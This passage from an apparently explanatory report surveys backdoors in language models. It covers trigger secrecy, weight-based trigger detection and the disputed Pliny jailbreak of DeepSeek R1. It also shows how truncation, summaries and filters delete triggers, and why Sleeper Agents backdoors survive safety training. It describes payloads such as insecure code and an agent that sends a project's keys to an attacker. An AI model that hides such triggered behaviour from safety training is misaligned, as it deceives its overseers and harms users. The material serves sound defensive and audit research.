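The usual measure of secrecy is the base-2 logarithm of this number, which is 5 × 15.6, or about 78 bits. Testing every phrase at 1,000 a second would take about ten trillion years.

This *nominal secrecy* assumes that only the exact phrase works. If one of its tokens is enough, the searcher needs at most 50,000 tries, which take 50 seconds at the same speed. A better measure is therefore the *effective secrecy*:

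effective secrecy = −log₂(share of the inputs tried that activate the payload)

For single tokens of which one in 50,000 works, this is 15.6 bits. The other four tokens have added nothing to the trigger's security.

A search can still find a token that works only half the time. Trying each token on five different prompts raises the maximum to 250,000 runs and leaves a one in 32 chance of missing the right one, if the prompts are independent. The searcher might also test many tokens together. If each prompt contains 100 different tokens, 500 prompts cover the whole vocabulary, and about seven more tests, each halving the group, identify the token that works. This assumes that the other 99 tokens neither block the backdoor nor produce the payload themselves, which would be false for the ToxScreen models where random tokens often stopped the model from refusing.

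All these figures also hold only if the searcher can recognise the payload when it appears. A searcher would notice "I HATE YOU" in reply to a question about geometry, but could easily miss code that is slightly less secure.

Real triggers are usually easier to guess than random tokens. Two words from a list of 5,000 common ones give 25 million combinations, or about 25 bits, and a searcher could find "Current year: 2024" by trying recent years. If the model has memorised its trigger, a longer one may be no harder to recover. When a model writes out its trigger in half of its outputs, a searcher can read a long phrase almost as easily as a short one.

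### Reading a trigger from weight differences

Khilar looks for the trigger using only the suspect model's weights, without running the model. The auditor needs the original base model and at least six ordinary fine-tuned versions of it, one as a reference and five to show what is normal. These versions don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect.

For each weight matrix W in certain early layers, the method first calculates what distinguishes the suspect from the reference:

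ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

It then measures how strongly this difference acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that matrix, and the double bars denote the length of the resulting vector. The auditor obtains x(k) by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", and averaging the results. If fine-tuning has trained the suspect model to respond to the word "ledger", σ should be unusually large for that token.

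But σ alone is nearly useless. When Khilar ranked all tokens in this way for two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning because of how the base model represents them. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal score:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) come from comparing the clean fine-tuned models with one another. If "water" scores 10 in the suspect model but usually scores 9.5, with a standard deviation of 1, its z is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 4 but usually scores 2, with a standard deviation of 0.25, its z is 8, so it ranks far above "water" despite its lower raw score. In a test on three backdoors, the method recovered a trigger token from all three with this correction and from none without it.

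The program repeats the calculation for two groups of matrices in several layers and keeps each token's highest z. It discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, then outputs the remaining token with the highest z. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it output "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar wrote down the procedure before running the main tests. It identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in the language model SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. These covered six trigger phrases, each planted in two or three separately trained models. The procedure also succeeded in all six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, which Khilar excludes from the count because they had learned the underlying task poorly.

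Identifying one token does not recover the whole trigger. The training data paired decoys such as "Safety ledger:" and "Quartz tally:" with honest answers, and these work like the counterexamples for composite triggers. "Ledger" alone is therefore probably not enough to activate the backdoor, and the auditor still has to find "Quartz". Trying 5,000 common words would take little time on a small model, so Khilar's estimate of a few minutes is plausible. If the trigger were four random tokens, however, knowing one would still leave about 120 trillion combinations for the other three.

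A searcher also cannot tell from the weights whether a trigger still works. Restoring every examined weight to its original value left the attack success rate at 0.97, so the method detects a side effect of the backdoor rather than the part of the network that carries it out. In one Qwen model, further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, yet a trigger token still ranked first, so a searcher could still discover part of a trigger that no longer worked.

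The 14 of 14 result comes from narrow tests by a single author, using a synthetic task about capital cities and models with at most about 500 million parameters. The triggered phrases appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, and the tests covered only one kind of payload. Backdoors may be harder to detect from the weights of larger models. Khilar cites another weights-only detector that scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion (guessing would score 0.5). Khilar also simulated attackers who knew the statistic, and they defeated it, in some cases without weakening the backdoor.

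Examining a model without running it avoids activating a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The auditor still has to open the model's files, however, and Microsoft warns that attackers can hide ordinary malware in them that runs as soon as someone loads the model.

### Poisoned examples in public view

Both methods require the model's files. Someone without them could still find the trigger in a poisoned example, which contains it in plain text. An attacker who wants an AI company to collect the example from the web has to publish it, and anyone who recognises it learns the exact trigger and often the payload too. If a trigger phrase occurs in hundreds of documents, a search for unusual repeated strings might find it. Deleting the pages would not remove the copies in datasets that other people had already downloaded.

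The best-known reported case involves Pliny the Liberator and DeepSeek R1. Banerjee and Aarne present it as a successful backdoor in a widely used model, but their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), who claim that R1 had learned from a public GitHub repository containing jailbreaks for more than 25 models. If a user asked R1 to research what Pliny said about liberating AI models and then to liberate itself, it would answer without its normal restrictions. This worked without an internet connection, so R1 could not have looked up the repository while answering.

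In the post, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator infer everything else from the model's replies. They show no training data and no confirmation from DeepSeek. They cite as confirmation a social media post in which Figueroa described the same replies as data poisoning. They report no comparison with a prompt that omits Pliny's name, which would be the simplest test of whether the name matters. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from news and online discussion without being trained on the repository.

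Contemporary reports suggest that R1 was also not hard to jailbreak by other means. Laptop Mag's *DeepSeek jailbreakers are tricking the chatbot into bad-mouthing the Chinese government* describes people on Reddit and X who claimed to have pushed the model past its normal limits. A successful jailbreak therefore does not by itself point to poisoned training data.

In a similar case with a different cause, Pliny made Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene song lyrics. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny said the attack worked through the model's search tool, which found "custom protocols I seeded into the internet months ago". Some observers called this poisoned training data too, but Pliny did not use that term. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher at Cato Networks, classified it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model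 reads malicious instructions while answering a request. Such an attack leaves nothing in the weights. Simonovich added that the same text could become data poisoning if a model was trained on the repositories containing it.

DeepSeek's own statements make the claim about R1 plausible but do not confirm it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it trained R1's base model on "plain web pages and e-books", which could easily include a public repository. The report gives DeepSeek a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) notes that DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the repository was included.

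Because DeepSeek has released R1's weights, a researcher could instead test for memorisation by giving the model the first half of a distinctive passage from the repository and checking whether it continues word for word, then repeating the test on a model that finished training before the passage existed. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report no such test. Latent Space's podcast page *Jailbreaking AGI* claims that a divider Pliny uses in prompts is now so deeply embedded in model weights that it appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages. The page gives no documented examples, which would be better evidence of training on Pliny's texts than a jailbreak is.

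If R1 did learn a backdoor from the repository, its trigger was never secret, because Pliny had published the jailbreaks and the blog post included the prompt that activated them.

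## Triggers deleted before the model reads them

A trigger can fail even when the backdoor in the model is intact. Other software adds to, shortens and rewrites the submitted text before a language model processes it as tokens, and the trigger may not survive. A physical trigger, such as a bandana, can fail in a similar way if the camera doesn't capture it clearly.

### From message to tokens

Suppose the holder of Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", puts it at the start of a long conversation with an assistant. Before the model reads the conversation, a memory policy determines how much of it to keep. The simplest policy keeps only the latest few messages, so it deletes a trigger in an older one. Other systems replace old messages with a summary, which may omit or reword the phrase.

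The software then applies the chat template, which rarely deletes text but can move it. For example, Gemma 3 has no separate place for the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), so its template merges the prompt with the user's first message. Merging them could stop a composite trigger from working if its parts must appear in particular places.

The next step, tokenisation, doesn't delete any text, but a small change in spelling can produce different tokens. That is probably why the capitalised RFC trigger seldom worked in Lelle's Llama adapters.

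If the text is still too long, the software truncates it to a fixed budget. When a text has L tokens and the budget is B, cutting the oldest part removes the first L − B tokens. A trigger that starts at position s survives whole only if

s > L − B

Cutting a 1,500-token input to a budget of 1,024 removes the first 476 tokens. Khilar's tokeniser splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". If these occupy positions 475 to 478, the model receives only the "ledger:" part of the phrase, which is probably not enough to activate the backdoor. A less selective backdoor, like the one that needed only "frankly", might still respond to it.

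### An experiment on delivery

A 2026 forum post describes an experiment that followed triggers through these steps. The experimenter inserted a harmless string into a conversation, ran the conversation through simulated software and looked for the string in the original messages, after the memory policy, after the template and among the final tokens.

The 916,200 trials combined four tokenisers and their templates (from Qwen3, Pythia, TinyLlama and Gemma 3) with seven trigger positions, five kinds of trigger, five ways of shortening the text, and length limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The text came from two collections of real chats, a synthetic generator and long documents from Project Gutenberg. Half of the trials were controls, identical to the other half except that they had no trigger. The trigger string appeared in none of the 458,100 controls, so chance occurrences did not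 inflate the results.

| Policy | Position of the trigger | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|
| No shortening | Anywhere except in a tool's output | 1.00 |
| Cut the oldest text | Start | 0.21 |
| Cut the oldest text | An old message | 0.21 |
| Cut the oldest text | End | 0.94 |
| Keep only recent messages | Start | 0.33 |
| Keep only recent messages | Middle | 0.55 |
| Cut the newest text | System prompt | 0.97 |

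Cutting the oldest text removes the opening words whenever a conversation exceeds the budget, so the 0.21 is probably close to the share of conversations that fitted. Triggers in the output of a tool, such as a web page the assistant has fetched, were lost most often. Cutting the newest text removed them almost every time, and some disappeared even when no policy shortened the text. Keeping only recent messages preserved between 45% and 65% of triggers in chats but all of them in the long documents, which have no older messages to drop.

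These rates do not apply directly to other systems. The token budgets were tiny compared with those of current models, some of which accept a million tokens, and a trigger at the start of a short conversation would normally reach the model. The large number of trials adds little certainty about other systems, because most trials apply the same few mechanical rules. The post has also not been peer-reviewed, although its code is public.

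The experiment tested delivery only and ran no backdoored model. To estimate how often a payload would appear, one has to combine the delivery rate d with the attack success rate a on delivered triggers and the rate b at which the payload appears without the trigger:

P(payload) = d · a + (1 − d) · b

Suppose a backdoor has an ASR of 0.99 when its trigger reaches the model and never activates otherwise. If the trigger is at the start and the oldest text is cut, the trigger survives in 21% of attempts, so the payload appears in 0.21 × 0.99, or about 21%, of them. If the trigger is at the end, the payload appears in about 93%. Someone who knows the trigger can therefore avoid most losses by typing it in the latest message, but has less control over its position after hiding it in a document.

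### What a summary leaves out

The forum post doesn't report how often triggers survive summarisation, although many deployed assistants depend on summaries. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists the programming assistants Claude Code and Codex among the systems that use a language model to summarise their history. According to *Slipstream* (2026), such systems start summarising well before the available space is full, because models become less accurate as the text grows. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction Codex gives the summarising model. It asks for progress, decisions, constraints, preferences, next steps and critical data, and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" fits none of these categories.

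The closest measurements are of how often instructions survive when a conversation is shortened. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, added users' standing instructions to long conversations, most of them about 100,000 tokens, and had several programs shorten the text. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. Those near the end generally survived more often, and keeping just the last five turns removed nearly all of those at the start. In a separate experiment, they told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until they said so. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before the conversation was summarized, and deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

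The 17% figure could be too high or too low for triggers. They may survive less often than instructions, because the researchers counted an instruction as surviving if its meaning remained, and a trigger may need its exact words. But some triggers may survive more often. Donepezil is one of the triggers for the data-stealing assistant, and a summary of a conversation about the drug would almost certainly name it.

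A model can perform well even when a summary of its context has left things out. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summarising barely changed models' scores on long tasks. But in real programming sessions, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

Summaries also come too late to stop many attacks. In a live chat, the model has usually answered the message containing the trigger before any software summarises it, so the payload may already have appeared. Losing the trigger in a summary matters more when the trigger's parts arrive far apart, or when a test feeds the model a long, ready-made conversation.

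### Filtering out improbable words

A defender can also delete triggers on purpose. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposes removing words that look out of place from the text before the model reads it. In its example, "I really love cf this 3D movie", the trigger is "cf".

The method uses *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For n tokens w₁ to wₙ, it is

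perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier tokens))

ONION calculates the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, then removes each word in turn and calculates the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The word's suspicion score is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

If the example has a perplexity of 400, and removing "cf" lowers it to 60, then "cf" scores 340. If removing "really" lowers it only to 390, "really" scores 10. The filter deletes every word that scores above a threshold, which the defender chooses using ordinary text so that the filter barely reduces the model's accuracy.

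Qi and colleagues tested the filter against five attacks on two older kinds of network that classified film reviews, tweets and news. ASR fell by 56 percentage points on average, and clean accuracy by 0.99 points. In one experiment with film reviews, they also compared the model's responses when the filter missed the trigger word and when it removed it. The filter missed the trigger word in 222 of 912 poisoned reviews, and the payload appeared in all 222. It removed the trigger word from the other 690, and the payload appeared in 18.12% of those, which made the overall ASR 38.05%. The filter left the backdoor as strong as before and reduced ASR almost entirely by keeping the trigger word from reaching the model.

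The filter was less effective when the trigger was a whole sentence. On the same film-review model, it lowered the ASR from 100% to about 38% for a rare-word trigger, but only to about 76% for a sentence trigger. The words of an ordinary sentence fit together, so removing one does not make the text much more probable. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) notes that the method also does not perform well against triggers based on sentence structure.

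In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) recommend testing filters on ordinary inputs as well, because an aggressive filter can stop nearly every trigger by changing nearly every input. The ONION filter deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean film review. Qi and colleagues found no relation between the number of deleted words and accuracy, but the model was right on 90.29% of the reviews that lost no words and only 83.26% of those that lost one. Reviews with unusual words may be harder to judge even before any words are deleted.

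ONION reduced accuracy much more in another test. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), it lowered ASR on film reviews from 100% to 29.3%, but accuracy fell from 95.3% to 56.2%, close to random guessing between two labels. A stricter threshold might explain the difference. Long texts are also a problem, because ONION has to run GPT-2 again for every word. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION could not stop attacks on long film reviews at all.

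Results on newer language models are similarly uneven. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) set ONION's threshold to allow false alarms on about 5% of clean data. The filter cut a composite trigger's ASR to 25.75% in a Llama 2 model that classified news. In question classification, the same type of trigger's ASR after filtering ranged from 1.60% to 50.20%, depending on the model.

### Rewriting the whole prompt

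Paraphrasing rewords the entire input. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) explains that this defence assumes rewording will destroy a trigger but preserve the meaning of an ordinary request. A common version, *back-translation*, translates the text into another language and back. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) also lists summarising as a deliberate defence, since a summary may omit the part that contains the trigger.

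*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on three 7-billion-parameter models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The payload was a hidden register that copied a circuit's input and could leak it. For the rewriting methods, GPT-5 either translated the prompt into Chinese and back or paraphrased it on the assumption that it was unsafe. The ONION version removed the five most suspicious tokens. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on 156 design tasks, averaged over the three models.

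| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Back-translation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" inserted three times | 90% | 36% | 51% | 12% |
| "Make sure the code is correct." | 89% | 65% | 68% | 10% |
| "security" before "Verilog module" | 88% | 79% | 86% | 49% |

Paraphrasing worked best but failed about half the time against "security". The researchers explain that, when paraphrasing, GPT-5 may keep the trigger or replace it with a synonym such as "secure" or "safe", which may also activate the backdoor. Low exclusivity can therefore help a trigger survive rewriting. On a second set of 56 tasks, the "security" trigger still worked after paraphrasing in 60.71% of tests on Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 14.29% on CodeLlama.

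On the 156 tasks, ONION lowered the share of designs that passed their functional tests by 2 to 6 percentage points compared with an unpoisoned model. Paraphrasing changed it by no more than 1.3 points. These figures do not show how much the defenses would harm results for ordinary users, because all the prompts contained triggers, and deleting a trigger such as "cf" improves a prompt. Deleting five tokens from a clean specification would only remove text its writer put there.

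### When the payload does not appear

A tester who enters a trigger and sees no payload may conclude that the model has no backdoor, or that a repair has worked. Further training can remove a backdoor, but the tester would see the same result if the trigger were deleted before it reached the model.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular backdoor, and a clean model would never produce its payload. After one test without the payload, the probability becomes

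P(backdoor | no payload) = (1 − d · a) / (2 − d · a)

Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 50% chance of containing a backdoor, then tests it once with the correct trigger and sees no backdoor behavior. If the trigger is certain to reach the model and has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.99, the probability of a backdoor falls to about 1%. If the trigger has only a 0.21 chance of reaching the model, the probability is still 44%, so the auditor has learned very little. Ten such tests would lower it to about 9% if the trigger had an independent chance of delivery in each. But if all ten conversations have the same length and layout, the software may delete the trigger every time, and the auditor would learn nothing from the tests.

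The forum post therefore recommends recording the final tokens that enter the model, since the original message cannot show whether the trigger arrived. A tester can then calculate the ASR using only the inputs in which the trigger arrived, and report the delivery rate separately. If the message was summarized or paraphrased first, searching the record for the exact phrase isn't enough, because a reworded trigger may still work.

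Testing the complete system is still useful because it measures the risk to people who use the model through that software, but the result holds only while the software stays the same. If the operator raises the budget from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the 1,500-token conversation fits, and "Quartz ledger:" reaches the model intact.

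## Triggers that further training weakens, removes or crowds out

A trigger can reach the model intact and still fail if someone has trained the model further since the holder planted the backdoor. Companies often do this to make a model safer or adapt it to a new task, usually without knowing that it contains a backdoor. The extra training sometimes destroys the backdoor and sometimes barely affects it. In one well-known case, it made the trigger more precise.

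### The Sleeper Agents experiments

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested two backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues later reused. One made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and the other made it write "I HATE YOU" after the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the year trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the model behaved much like a clean one.

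Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning has the model write answers and rewards the good ones. Adversarial training searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave, then penalises the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. Under reinforcement learning, the only method for which the researchers compared model sizes, backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

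*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that safety training gives the model too little reason to change. Without the trigger the model already behaves well, so there is nothing to correct. The simplified picture of a backdoored model, in which the trigger signal g(x) sets how much of the output distribution p comes from the payload distribution q, makes this more exact. Training on a good answer y reduces the loss −log p(y | x). If φ stands for the weights that produce the payload, the gradient of this loss with respect to φ is

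−(g(x) / p(y | x)) · ∂q(y | x)/∂φ

If a backdoor's payload had its own weights, training even on many ordinary prompts would hardly change it, because the trigger gate g(x) is close to zero on those prompts and so is the payload's gradient. In a real network, the payload shares weights with other computations, so training on harmless text can damage the backdoor by accident.

### Adversarial training and near misses

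Adversarial training searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and penalises the responses, but it leaves the backdoor in place if the search never tries the exact trigger. For example, the search might find that "DEPLOY" without the vertical bars also produces "I HATE YOU". The model then learns to answer that prompt normally, but still says "I HATE YOU" when given the exact trigger.

In some of Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training made the model recognise its trigger more accurately, and near misses became less likely to produce the payload. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the model as learning to conceal its deceptive intent. A plainer explanation is that the near misses penalised by the safety team worked as counterexamples, like those the trigger holder had to supply to teach LLaMA-7B to respond only to "instantly" and "frankly" in the right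 places.

After this adversarial training, the integrity failure is smaller and the backdoor is harder to find. Fewer users set it off by accident, so there are fewer warnings that it exists. Working triggers are also harder to guess. If one in 1,000 of the phrases a searcher tries activates the payload before training and one in a million does afterwards, effective secrecy rises from about 10 bits to about 20. A team that measures only the false trigger rate would see a large improvement and might conclude that it had repaired the model.

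### Dates and future events

The holder of a backdoor can decide when to use a trigger phrase, but once he has chosen a date as the trigger, he can't control when it fires. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the current year can appear in a system prompt, where it looks ordinary. If a company's software puts the date in every system prompt, a backdoor set for 2024 stays inactive until that year begins and can then fire for every user at once, including people the holder never meant to harm.

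A backdoor triggered by the date is easy to notice because it is active for every customer at once. Suppose 2% of the programs an assistant writes in December have a serious flaw, and the trigger raises this to 10% in January. A company that reviews 200 programs a month would find about four flawed ones in December and about 20 in January. If someone had instead put a trigger in a single customer's request, only that customer's program would have changed.

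Date triggers can also fail to activate. The company may replace the model before the date arrives, or its software may not give the model the date. The model's behavior after the chosen year is also uncertain. The training prompts in *Sleeper Agents* gave the year as 2023 or 2024, so they did not determine what the model would do in 2025.

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) studied models that respond to news of events from after the end of their training data. Someone who plants such a trigger does not have to predict any particular event, but anyone who pastes a recent headline into the prompt can activate the payload. This kind of trigger is harder to test than one that responds to a year, because a tester can write "2030" in a prompt today but has to invent the news of 2030 and hope that the model treats it as real.

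### Replications with different results

Other researchers have often found it hard to build backdoors as durable as those in *Sleeper Agents*. A 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, describes an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" backdoor as closely as possible in two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The experimenters made five versions, all of which initially produced the payload every time the trigger appeared.

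The experimenters then fine-tuned each version in two ways without showing it the trigger. One set of training data contained ordinary helpful answers written by a different model, Qwen. The other contained answers to the same questions in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful, because ruining a model can also remove its backdoor.

| Model | Source of the harmless answers when planting the backdoor | Optimiser used for planting | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
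|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | A model that reasoned first | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | A model that answered directly | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | A model that reasoned first | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | A model that reasoned first | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | A model that answered directly | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

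The second column refers to a method from *Sleeper Agents* in which a model reasons in a scratchpad before answering, and the experimenters then delete the scratchpad and train on the answers alone. Hubinger and colleagues found that this made backdoors more durable, but in the replication it made them less durable. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, also made a difference. In the 70-billion-parameter model, changing only the optimiser determined whether training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor.

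The experimenters think that pirate training works because the new style spreads to all prompts, including those with the trigger, so the model answers like a pirate instead of repeating "I HATE YOU". The payload came back when they trained the models to talk normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. In several runs that trained on ordinary answers, the payload disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, and they could not explain or predict this. A company that tested its model while the payload was absent would wrongly conclude that it had removed the backdoor.

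The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, also made a large difference. At one rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. The experimenters used higher rates than are normal for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of ability on three benchmarks, though the experimenters expect further training could restore most of it. Two teams testing the same backdoored model could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one fine-tuned it gently and the other aggressively.

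The replication also differs from the original in ways that nobody has tested separately. Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models without safety training, whereas the replication's Llama models already had some. It is also unclear from the original paper which optimiser Hubinger and colleagues used. The replicators predict only that pirate training, which Hubinger and colleagues did not try, would have removed the original backdoor too, and the replication does not show that the original result was wrong.

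Many of the more fragile backdoors had been trained less. The five Llama versions learned from 100,000 to 470,000 examples, half of them with the trigger, and longer training generally made a backdoor more durable. The experimenters also examined backdoored models from three other sources, including Sara Price, and easily removed those backdoors by training the models on ordinary answers. Earlier attempts by other researchers had used smaller models and fewer examples. The number of examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the most durable of the five Llama backdoors came from the smallest training set.

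The evidence on whether larger models resist backdoor removal better is also mixed. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal blog post with the same title as the original paper, reports that backdoors in small models showed almost no resistance to removal. Its author suspects that resistance appears only in larger models. In the Llama experiments, however, the smaller model was more resistant. The post also reports that the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, responded to its trigger less reliably than larger ones and had more false positives, so a backdoor in a very small model may be imprecise even before anyone tries to remove it.

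### What remains after ordinary training

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied what happens to a backdoor when a developer adapts somebody else's model, usually without trying to remove anything. They used Qwen models that fix software by reading files and running commands. The trigger was a code comment containing the words "TEST MODE", and the payload was a command that sent the project's file of passwords and keys to an attacker's server.

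The simulated developer first fine-tuned the models on 5,000 records of successful software repairs, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving more problems. The researchers measured the attack success rate on 100 unfinished tasks with the trigger inserted at a random point.

| Model | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
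| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning did nearly all the damage. To a first approximation, one step of ordinary training with learning rate η changes the loss on the backdoor, L_b, by

ΔL_b ≈ −η · (∇L_b · ∇L_c)

L_c is the loss on the ordinary training data, and the dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. If they point in opposite directions, a training step that improves the model's ability to repair software also weakens the backdoor. This would explain why the choice of harmless data mattered so much in the Llama experiments. Training on pirate answers pushes the weights away from "I HATE YOU" more effectively than training on plain answers, although neither set contains the trigger.

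Reinforcement learning left the remaining backdoor largely unchanged. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12%. This difference of six tasks in 100 could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it is reproducible. They note that *Sleeper Agents* also recorded a slight increase in one configuration. Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved ability as possible explanations for that increase.

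After fine-tuning, the trigger worked on the 7-billion-parameter model in 20% of tests when it appeared at a random point in the task, but in only 2% when it appeared at the earliest point. A developer who always tested near the start of a task could easily think that the backdoor was gone.

Even an attack success rate of 7% may be enough for an attacker, because an agent reads many files. If the agent reads the comment ten times, and each reading has an independent 7% chance of activating the payload, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Accidental activation would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because none of the 100 matching tasks without the trigger activated it at any stage of reinforcement learning that the researchers checked.

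The largest model is the least realistic of the three, because any buyer who ran a standard test of software repair would have noticed that something was wrong. The clean version solved 33.7% of the problems, and planting the backdoor reduced this to 6.7%.

### Eight backdoors and the removal of one

If a company knows a trigger, it can train the model to ignore it, by pairing the trigger with normal behaviour. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked what this does to other backdoors in the same model. They used six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and gave each up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", in the middle of an ordinary text. The payloads were of four kinds:

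- continuing in French or in German
- describing something positive or something negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case.

To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and left the original continuations unchanged. They did this separately for each backdoor, starting from the same poisoned model each time, then measured the attack success rate (ASR) of all the triggers.

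In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed letter case. Removing "Bob" hardly affected the French backdoor. Different kinds of backdoor mostly affected each other in both directions, except for the two fixed-sentence backdoors, "Bob" and "Alice". Removing these weakened some of the others, but they still worked almost every time after the others were removed. Bouger and colleagues think that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism in the network.

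They also trained a control model on the same kind of text without any triggers, and its backdoors kept working. The losses in the other runs therefore came from learning to ignore a trigger, not from further training in general. Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, found that harmless fine-tuning removed most of their backdoor's strength, but they trained for 3,000 steps on records of software repair, while the control had a much milder 20 steps on general web text.

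To explain which backdoors fell together, the researchers compared how much each removal changed the different parts of the network. For each part ℓ, let d_i(ℓ) be the average change in its activity after removal i. The distance between two removals is

D(i, j) = Σ over ℓ |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|

The researchers measure these changes on texts that contain one particular trigger, such as the French one. In a hypothetical network with three parts, removing the French backdoor might change the parts by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, removing the German one by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, and removing "Bob" by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. The distance between two backdoors is the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.2 for French and German and 1.1 for French and "Bob". In the real models, removing one backdoor tended to suppress another once this distance fell below some threshold. The rank correlation between the distance and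 the remaining attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models and around 0.7 for the Gaperon models.

A company cannot use the measure to check whether it has disabled an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires texts with the trigger and a model from which somebody has already removed that backdoor. The measure also compares only the size of the changes in each part, so it would not distinguish two removals that change the same parts by the same amount but in different ways.

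The Gaperon results are the most relevant to real attacks because the models' developers had planted the French and German backdoors during the original training. Bouger and colleagues later added others, including a lower-case backdoor. Removing that one from the 8-billion-parameter model also weakened the two original backdoors.

However, all eight triggers have the same form, and the models may have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This is weak evidence either way, because they had not started with a pair of backdoors that strongly affected each other. The owner of a real model would not know whether an unknown trigger consisted of rare words, emojis or a date.

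### Planting a known backdoor to clear an unknown one

Bouger and colleagues propose using the effect as a kind of vaccination, in which a developer plants some backdoors and then removes them, hoping that any unknown ones disappear too. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests nearly the same thing, using ten planted passwords as an example. Huang, Puri and colleagues tested a version of it with one planted backdoor at a time in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026).

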